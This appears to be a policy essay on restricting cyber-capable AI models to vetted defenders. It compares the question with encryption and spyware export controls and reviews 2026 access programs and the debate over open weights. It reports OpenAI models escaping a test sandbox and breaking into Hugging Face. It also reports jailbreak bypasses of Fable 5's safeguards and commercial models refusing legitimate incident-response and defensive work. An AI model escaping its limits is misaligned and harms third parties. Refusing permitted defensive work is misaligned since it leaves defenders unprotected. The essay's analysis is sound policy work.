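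Public health researchers disagree about how far to restrict antibiotics. Murray and colleagues (2022) attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to resistant bacteria. But Laxminarayan and colleagues (2016) estimated that giving antibiotics to every child who needs them would prevent about 445,000 pneumonia deaths a year among children under five. A strict prescription rule can cause deaths in a district with no doctor to write prescriptions, so the best policy may be to restrict antibiotics in rich cities and expand access in poor villages.

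Like antibiotics, some security tools can become less effective with wide use. Attackers can study a detector, for example, to learn how to evade it. But a software patch does not stop working when many people install it. The antibiotic argument therefore supports restricting some detectors but gives little reason to restrict patches.

### Body armor

A bulletproof vest can't injure anyone, and the US National Institute of Justice credits body armor with saving the lives of more than 3,000 police officers. But armor also protects people who plan to shoot at the police. In 1997 two bank robbers in heavy armor fought the Los Angeles police for about 44 minutes, partly because officers' handguns couldn't penetrate it.

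In 2002 Congress made it a federal crime for anyone convicted of a violent felony to buy, own or possess body armor. Defendants have a defense if they can show that they needed the armor for lawful work and had their employer's written certification. Everyone else may buy it under federal law. Unlike vetting, this approach doesn't require buyers to prove that they are trustworthy. It costs little to run and preserves access for nearly all honest users. However, it misses attackers without a criminal record, and federal law doesn't require sellers to check buyers' records.

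A gunman wearing body armor killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. A security guard shot him, but the armor stopped the bullet, and the gunman killed the guard. New York then banned most sales of body armor to people outside certain professions. The law at first covered soft vests but not the hard plates the gunman had worn, so the legislature extended it within weeks.

Opponents of such bans argue that shopkeepers and residents of dangerous neighborhoods have as good a reason to want a bulletproof vest as the police do. So can people with old convictions, who may be at unusually high risk of being shot. There is little evidence about whether either law has saved lives. The federal law is easier to defend because it places little burden on people who have done nothing wrong. A similar rule would be hard to apply to AI models, because a state-backed intruder or an anonymous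 criminal has no conviction on file.

### Strong encryption

Measured by the effort each side needs, encryption favors defense more clearly than any other technology discussed here. It scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. Each extra bit in the key adds almost no work for the user and doubles the eavesdropper's work. The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys per second.

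| Key length | Where it was common in the 1990s | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software that American companies exported | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES, the US government's own standard | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | Web browsers for the American market | About 10 billion trillion years |

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI feared losing wiretaps at home. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export products only if they limited keys to about 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered users outside the United States a version of its browser with weaker encryption. In 1995 a researcher in France, Damien Doligez, decrypted a test message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

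US export controls on encryption hurt defenders more than they hindered determined adversaries. Foreign banks and shoppers got weak protection, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could find it elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann had the source code of his encryption program, PGP, published as a book, which the controls didn't cover, and people abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong consumer encryption to most of the world after a technical review.

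Servers had to support the weak ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators never switched them off after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening request so that it seemed to ask for export-grade encryption. The website replied with a short 512-bit key, and because of a programming mistake, many browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong one. (Keys of this type are longer than those in the table because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number.) Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and the attacker could then read or change the traffic. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack.

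Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked on browsers without FREAK's programming mistake. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number for their calculations. After a week of preparation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The victims of both attacks included Americans, although the export rules were intended to weaken only foreigners' encryption.

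Security researchers usually draw the lesson that a government can't weaken encryption only for its enemies, and advocates of open AI models now cite the same history. Law enforcement and intelligence officials have disputed that lesson, arguing that export controls delayed the everyday use of strong encryption and kept many messages readable for years, and that criminals and terrorists now use encryption that investigators can't break even with a warrant. The intelligence gained is mostly secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the damage. Some of the blame for the flaws exposed in 2015 also belongs to the programmers who made the mistake behind FREAK and to the operators who left an obsolete option enabled for fifteen years.

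Even with these doubts, the case against the controls is strong. They were designed to give defenders a worse product, and good alternatives were easy to find. A poorly designed vetting program for AI models, by contrast, may leave people without a tool but needn't weaken the protection they already have.

### Intrusion software

Governments made another mistake with security technology in 2013, this time while trying to protect people. European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents. In response, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control list.

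The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures on a device in order to extract data or run outside instructions. They controlled the technology for developing it and the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, but not the software itself. As a result, a researcher who explains to a software maker in another country how a flaw can be exploited may be exporting controlled technology. A multinational company might have needed a license to discuss an attack with its own foreign engineers.

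When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn, researchers were to demonstrate flaws at a hacking contest in Tokyo so that manufacturers could fix them, but Hewlett-Packard withdrew because moving the findings across borders was legally difficult. The department dropped its proposal, and American negotiators asked the other members for changes to the agreement.

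In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that their export controls on intrusion software would not cover technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command and operate intrusion software. The United States put its own version into force in 2022, with a broad exception for exports to most countries and tighter limits for certain governments.

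Human rights groups had supported the original aim, and the controls gave governments some power over the spyware trade. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export license of Hacking Team, one of the best-known sellers, and made it apply separately for sales outside the European Union. But other companies, some in countries outside the arrangement, continued to sell spyware. The critics who forced the revision mostly objected to the definition, and many would have accepted a control on selling surveillance systems to abusive governments. The 2013 text described how the software works, which is much the same for a spy and for someone trying to stop one, while the 2017 exemptions depend on what people are doing with the knowledge.

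## What did restricting cyber-capable AI models to vetted defenders gain and cost?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI granted access to AI models based on who users were and what work they did, an idea similar to that of the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions. The programs produced a sizable record of how managed access works in practice, though the companies supplied most of it.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | First users |
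|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners |
| April 14 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security professionals |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | A few trusted Glasswing partners |
| August 10 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users in the Daybreak Red tier |
| November 5 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier |

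### Who got in

Glasswing started with eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

In an update that May, Anthropic wrote that it expected defenders to gain in the long run, because developers would eventually catch flaws before releasing their software. For now, it said, models found flaws faster than people could repair them, and no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like this. It therefore gave access first to organizations whose repairs protect the most people.

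In June Anthropic added as partners about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, also admits individuals. In February, OpenAI began letting people verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Criminals can have valid IDs, so the check mainly makes misuse riskier for the user, because the company can connect an attack with a name. Choosing well-known organizations, as Anthropic did, gives better evidence of what the model will be used for, but it leaves out freelance researchers.

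### How the tiers work

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider program for cyber defenders, into two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI guards its general models against misuse with external filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, and with training that makes the models refuse some requests even when the filters are off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the filters for approved users, while Red gives them special models that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less.

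OpenAI tested how often each arrangement answers high-risk requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general model), standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made little difference here because the model still refused 98 percent of the requests. One request was for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's password prompts, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a program could help a thief take over the accounts of a company's employees, or help a tester show the company how an intruder could do it.

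The 2 percent figure doesn't describe ordinary defensive work. Blue users can search for flaws, review code, analyze malicious software and check patches, and OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders. Refusing nearly all high-risk requests loses roughly the share of the defensive benefit that depends on them. OpenAI's test doesn't measure that share, because the company chose the requests for their difficulty and not to match what defenders typically ask. A permissive model also isn't always the better tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

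The difference between the tiers remained when GPT-6 Cyber arrived in November. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it completed 95 percent of the tasks in a test of building remote attacks. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, refused all of them in the Blue tier. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had still planned to sell Astra to the general public within days of its September launch, keeping only its most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

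Older models move to wider groups as new ones appear. With the November launch, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and let more organizations and individual researchers use Astra in Blue, according to Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište*. Anthropic's three October tiers, by contrast, all include its most capable models, so they presumably differ in what the safeguards block.

Vetted users are still monitored. In Glasswing, automated classifiers look for misuse but don't block the partners' requests, according to notes on the documentation that Anthropic published with the model. OpenAI limits its users to approved purposes, monitors them and makes them sign legal statements about their work. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware key, a physical device, so that a stolen password is not enough. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also limited the internet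 addresses from which a customer can connect, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*. The hardware keys and address limits make accounts harder to steal, but they do less to stop a vetted member from misusing the model, and monitoring may catch that member only after the first attack.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox as it had with Anthropic's previous model two versions earlier. Outsiders can't check the total because Anthropic has withheld most of the details.

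Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce the flaws its models reported in open-source software. By May, the firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent deserved a high or critical rating, so even a very good model leaves people a lot of sorting to do.

Anthropic also keeps a public count of how many of these flaws maintainers have fixed. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

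| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken, some flaws will never need a repair, and maintainers fix others without announcing it. However, "fixed" means only that a patch exists, and many users may not have installed it.

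Restricting Mythos Preview doesn't explain all of this work. The dashboard combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, some of which anyone can use. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's records, found several cases where a fix apparently came out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one, another company had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic deserves less credit for finding such flaws, but they were also the most urgent to fix, since attackers may also be able to find anything that two defenders can find independently.

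A public model may have led to more fixes at first than the restricted one. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells to the general public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Over several months, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic explains that the customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes often depend on volunteers. The comparison is weak evidence about which model is better, but it suggests that a less capable model whose users can fix what it finds may do more good than a stronger one whose findings wait to be fixed.

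OpenAI reports fewer findings but more complete repairs. By its own August count, OpenAI and its partners had identified 858 issues in 41 open-source projects and written 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers accepted. Accepted patches are better evidence than a company's count of findings because someone outside the company had to approve them.

The most striking figure from the November launch concerns the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI's figure of 948 counted exploits or patches. The most detailed account, Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, resolves most of the disagreement:

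| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Cases with a working exploit | 1,169 |
| Distinct cases after grouping by candidate patch | 948 |
| Fixed in the official kernel after ten days | 61 |
| Fixes waiting to go in | 43 |

OpenAI's agents could exploit 948 separate flaws. OpenAI counted flaws as separate if they needed different patches. Each exploit lets someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. The whole search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw.

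According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites the news site CyberScoop, maintainers had patched everything OpenAI reported. That can't be true of all 948. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still working on other fixes. After ten days, the fixes covered only about 11 percent of the total, even counting those not yet applied.

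OpenAI said its model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity. According to Playtech.ro, Mozilla's October 27 security bulletin credited OpenAI researchers with finding several of the flaws fixed in Firefox 159. This partly supports OpenAI's claim but doesn't verify all 81 flaws.

OpenAI ran the Linux search itself, and Anthropic did most of its open-source scanning itself. Much of the documented gain therefore came from AI developers using their own models and passing on the results, which they could have done without giving outside users access. The partners' gains may be larger but are harder to check. Anthropic gives one example of an avoided loss, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

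### Refused, overloaded or left out

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were complaining about the leading models refusing legitimate work. By November, some researchers were saying that the limits in Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI widened both tiers that month, which addressed part of this complaint, but a researcher who needs a working exploit still has to qualify for Red.

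In one case in July, OpenAI's own models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face on the incident, and it asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

Hugging Face's responders reportedly tried to investigate a break-in with commercial AI models, but the models refused to help. The responders then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any attacker could also download. Investigators usually have to show a model the intruder's commands and code, and a filter that checks only the text may flag this as an attack. A vetting program could have solved this problem if the responders had enrolled beforehand, but an organization in the middle of a break-in can't wait for someone to review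 its application.

Vetting outside users also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it began inside the developer's own tests. An honest, fully vetted user could still start a search that goes wrong. OpenAI later used a simulation of the incident in training GPT-6 Cyber. In the company's tests, the new model exploited services outside its assigned limits 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

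Unlike the researchers whose requests were refused, some open-source maintainers were getting more than they could handle. Several told Anthropic they had no capacity left, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write patches. Low-quality reports written with other AI tools were already taking up their time. Yet nearly two thirds of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had not gone through one of the security firms first, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

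Both companies offered maintainers help. Anthropic lets them apply for access through a separate open-source program and has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps them sort through reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet has people check findings before maintainers see them. It produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week, according to CyberMaterial. Reviewing and repairing flaws soon proved to be the bottleneck, but Anthropic's original commitment included only $4 million for open-source organizations, compared with up to $100 million for running the model.

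Many other defenders were left out because of where they were. All the launch partners that Anthropic named are based in the United States. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further. People elsewhere still benefit when Microsoft or a Linux developer fixes software that they also use. They benefit less when the vulnerable software was written locally, such as a national tax system, because partners abroad have no reason to inspect it. A government outside the program may also wonder whether a foreign company or that company's government can withdraw access at short notice, and events in June showed that the US government could.

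### The export-control directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. Three days later, the company received a government order barring foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

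The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what those models already posed.

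Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order gave no details of the concern and didn't come from a transparent process set out in law. It also argues that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The government could answer that the model was three days old and that a minor bypass might be the first sign of a serious one. But the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's side of the dispute.

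The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government had let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again a few days earlier. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

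Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Anthropic passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic was already blocking many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who slightly tricked the filter still couldn't reach the dangerous ones. Blocking more of these requests reduces both misuse and legitimate use, and Anthropic has not published how much of either it prevents.

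Under the directive, vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 because of a problem with the safeguards on Fable 5, a different product. This drawback of managed access has little to do with screening individual users. The directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so defenders who already had Mythos Preview presumably kept it, which limited the damage. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Defenders who rely on such a model daily now have to plan for losing it suddenly.

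### Estimating coverage and leakage

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools, so the program had reached roughly one in a thousand of them at most. Coverage, the share of open access's defensive benefit that managed access still delivers, was surely much higher, because the partners maintain software that billions of people use.

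Coverage may have been close to complete for widely used open-source software, where maintainers were already the bottleneck. It was probably lower where organizations write and repair their own software. The 2,100 repairs with Opus 4.7 show that such organizations can act quickly when they have a tool, but also that a public model met some of the need. Coverage may have been very low for urgent investigations if Hugging Face's experience was typical, but one case can't establish that.

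Defenders can take some protective measures without access to a restricted model. After testing Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model could exploit weakly defended systems, and recommended regular updates, strict access controls and good record-keeping. A hospital that isn't in any access program can do all of these if it has the staff.

The evidence about leakage, the share of misuse that still happens despite the restrictions, is thinner. The strongest sign of it is that OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-5.5, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's ordinary users still faced OpenAI's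 safeguards, so the head start Anthropic gave defenders soon depended partly on how well those safeguards worked. Open-weight models, which were some months behind, had no such protection.

Neither company has announced how many applicants it turned away, how long honest applicants waited, or how many members it expelled for misuse. No vetted member is known to have carried out an attack, which is mildly reassuring, but a careful intruder would try to hide which model helped. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the programs prevented, and repairing a flaw prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have exploited it. Public counts of serious flaws have risen recently, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks those reported by 21 notable organizations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase. But a higher count can mean that defenders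 are making software safer, or that people who update slowly are exposed to more published flaws.

The developers expanded their programs in stages, which could help them measure how much access helps defenders. Anthropic admitted one group of organizations in April and another in June, so it could compare how many break-ins each group suffered between those dates and how fast each repaired its software. However, the first group included some of the world's best-defended companies, which would distort the comparison. A fairer test would admit half of a pool of equally qualified applicants a few months before the rest and count the attacks on both groups.

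## How strong is the case for opening such models to everyone?

Some security practitioners would rather give capable models to every defender now than admit defenders in batches and count the attacks. Several of their arguments support only a monitored service that anyone can join, not open weights. Others show that a restriction won't last, but a temporary restriction could still do some good.

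### Defenders' numbers and motives

Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more of the chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack and can test it before release, when attackers usually can't reach it. Saxe spent four years at Meta, where he started the team that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models. He has since co-founded the company Abundant Security, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, so he may have a commercial interest in wide access.

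In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, whether a tool helps the attacker can depend on how much effort each side starts with. In the example with ten flaws, a tool that triples both sides' productivity helps the attacker if each side starts with one unit of effort. But if the defender starts with three units and the attacker with one, the tool reduces the attacker's zero-days from 0.7 to 0.3.

Even if defenders outnumber attackers overall, they may be outnumbered at a particular target. Millions of engineers guard separate networks, and an engineer at a bank doesn't protect a water company. An attacker can try all of these networks and choose the weakest. Saxe's argument is stronger for widely used software, where many people can search the same code for flaws and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

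Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain than attackers. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he recalls that testers who tried to break into his employers' networks succeeded to an alarming degree, so skilled attackers can get in with or without a new model. A company, meanwhile, might eventually have a hundred AI agents repairing flaws for each human security engineer. He argues that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI would already have caused a visible surge in break-ins. He saw no such surge, but promised to say so if the evidence favored locking down a model.

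This argument applies to attackers who are already skilled. Jaya Baloo, who also opposes restriction, makes a good case for it when asked to argue the other side in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She says a capable model can compress years of expertise into something many more people can use. A restriction might not stop a government's hackers, but it could hinder and delay other attackers.

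Saxe wants developers to offer the best closed models widely, but "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response" rather than without restrictions. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he explains that a developer's logs can expose an attacker's methods and targets after the fact, and he thinks the risk of exposure helped keep attackers from using AI agents. The same reasoning counts against open weights, because once Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, he wrote, attackers could run it privately on eight high-end chips and easily retrain it to accept any request.

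Monitoring fails when an attacker logs in as someone else. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon observed through its decoy servers in October and early November. The attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to run the models that searched for more keys. A developer may eventually notice the unusual activity, but its records will at first link the activity to the person whose key was stolen.

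Baloo argues that restricting access slows defenders more than attackers. She is chief operating officer and chief information security officer at Aisle, which develops AI for finding and repairing software flaws, so restrictions on capable models could affect the company's business. She says defenders have too little time and too few people, while attackers rarely worry about budgets or procurement rules. Large companies can hire experts to make up for a missing tool, but small public institutions can't. Defenders also need to understand an attack to judge how serious a flaw is, so a model that refuses to discuss attacks is less useful for repairs.

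These are good reasons to admit more defenders, and to do it faster, but they don't show that criminals should have the same access. A program that enrolled small organizations in advance and paid for their use would answer much of Baloo's complaint. She wants policymakers to ask whether a tool's total defensive benefit outweighs its offensive advantage, but that compares open access with a world where nobody has the tool. Her own example, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is better because it compares two policies. Under it, US officials who learn of a flaw ask whether disclosing it or keeping it secret is better for society.

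Baloo expects defenders to gain more over five years but thinks attackers have the momentum now. Anthropic made much the same forecast when it restricted Mythos Preview, so the forecast doesn't settle the disagreement about access.

### Restrictions that leak or expire

Saxe also thinks nobody can stop these capabilities from spreading, which would require more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan or climate change. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) likewise infers from a June warning by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious actors. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, adds that one person with access and the wrong goals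 could leak a closed model. He considers leaks the real risk, since developers publish open models only after testing them and after similar models have been available as a service for some time.

A possible leak is still better than certain publication. If a model's weights have a one in five chance of leaking within a year, keeping them private protects people in the other four cases, and better security could improve the odds. Even a restriction of a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to make repairs.

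A rival's open model doesn't give a developer much reason to publish its own. If an equivalent model is already on the internet, publishing another adds little to what either attackers or defenders can do. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries have capable models. This is prudent under any access policy, even for a hospital whose government restricts every model it can.

Restrictions on closed models also affect which requests the models refuse, as well as who has a given level of skill. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks but refused none of the dangerous ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. Closed models can still be tricked,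 and another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that defeated the safeguards of two of them. But their developers can block such a prompt once they learn of it.

### Who controls the defender's tools

The case for publishing weights is stronger when it rests on avoiding dependence on the companies that run closed models. On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that more than 70 companies backed the letter. By August 3, the number of backers had grown to more than 270 companies and organizations, including OpenAI and Google.

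The signatories acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified copies. They answer that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent teams can find and repair more flaws. They also warn that closed models give a few companies control of critical technology and create single points of failure.

The letter opposes a ban, which is a weaker position than demanding that developers publish every model. OpenAI signed it and still kept its most permissive cyber models for vetted customers. Many signatories also have commercial reasons to favor open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the companies that run them, and smaller firms use these models to build products without paying a closed developer.

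Managed access cannot fully eliminate single points of failure. A provider may refuse an urgent request, as Hugging Face's responders found, or a government may order a model offline. An organization that keeps the weights on its own machines can continue working in either case. But a backup doesn't have to be the most capable model available. Hugging Face used one that was some months behind, so the need for a backup could justify publishing good models while restricting the most dangerous ones for a time.

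Anthropic didn't sign, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

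Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected two claims he found in it, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

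The letter is more cautious than Amodei suggests. It says open models "broaden defensive capability", but not that defenders gain more than attackers. That makes its claim harder to refute but less useful for deciding on access, because it doesn't compare the two sides' gains. Amodei's example from biology doesn't settle the matter for software, which people can often repair within weeks. Testing would help only partly, because a laboratory can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated hospital but not how quickly thousands of real hospitals will update their systems. Amodei also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to them.

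Saxe makes a separate argument for American open weights. He imagines models under the Chinese government's indirect control doing 80 percent of the AI work in liberal democracies, including running commands on their servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would help attackers work unobserved, but thinks depending on China is far more dangerous. He gives no estimate of either danger. His argument would favor publication even if AI helped attackers more than defenders, since it is about who supplies ordinary software. But it may not require publishing models with the most dangerous skills, because a model doesn't need to be able to build exploits to run a company's servers.

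### Power over who may defend themselves

A company or government that controls access to a defensive tool decides who may use it. It could turn away a dissident newspaper or a competitor, or cut off a country during a trade dispute. The more defenders need the tool, the more power this control gives. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions deserve scrutiny if measures against AI risk can also be used as political leverage over the industry.

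The June export-control order is the strongest evidence for this worry, even if officials had genuine security reasons for it. Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, reports that the order raised alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose newsletter, Interconnects, later signed the July letter, had warned of a similar danger in April. He wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the world can't rely on a single private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

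Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei dismissed as false the choice between regulating AI, which critics say concentrates power, and distributing it widely. A law could, for example, require gatekeepers to publish their criteria and let refused applicants appeal, and several independent organizations could handle admissions. These measures would make it harder to abuse control over access. But they depend partly on governments, which could ignore or repeal them, whereas nobody can withdraw a copy of a model that a defender has already downloaded.

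Still, publishing weights gives most power to people who can afford to run them. Lambert roughly estimated that a model on the scale of Mythos Preview might need about 100 high-end chips, costing some $10,000 a day. That is easy for a foreign government to pay but too much for a small newspaper or clinic. Smaller models narrow this gap, as GLM-5.2 did, but they are also easier for criminals to afford.

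Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, offers a broader version of the argument for spreading power. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralized" or "democratic". He wants people to develop technologies that make defense easier faster than they do now, including vaccines, air filtration and software that can be proved free of certain errors. If such protection is cheap and widespread, people have less need for a powerful authority to keep them safe.

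This is a good reason to publish a tool that repairs memory errors or checks a program before release. It is less clearly a reason to publish a general model that can also build attacks, since under d/acc developers should choose what to build as well as spread it. Buterin doesn't reject all central control. In 2025 he discussed, as a fallback, a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

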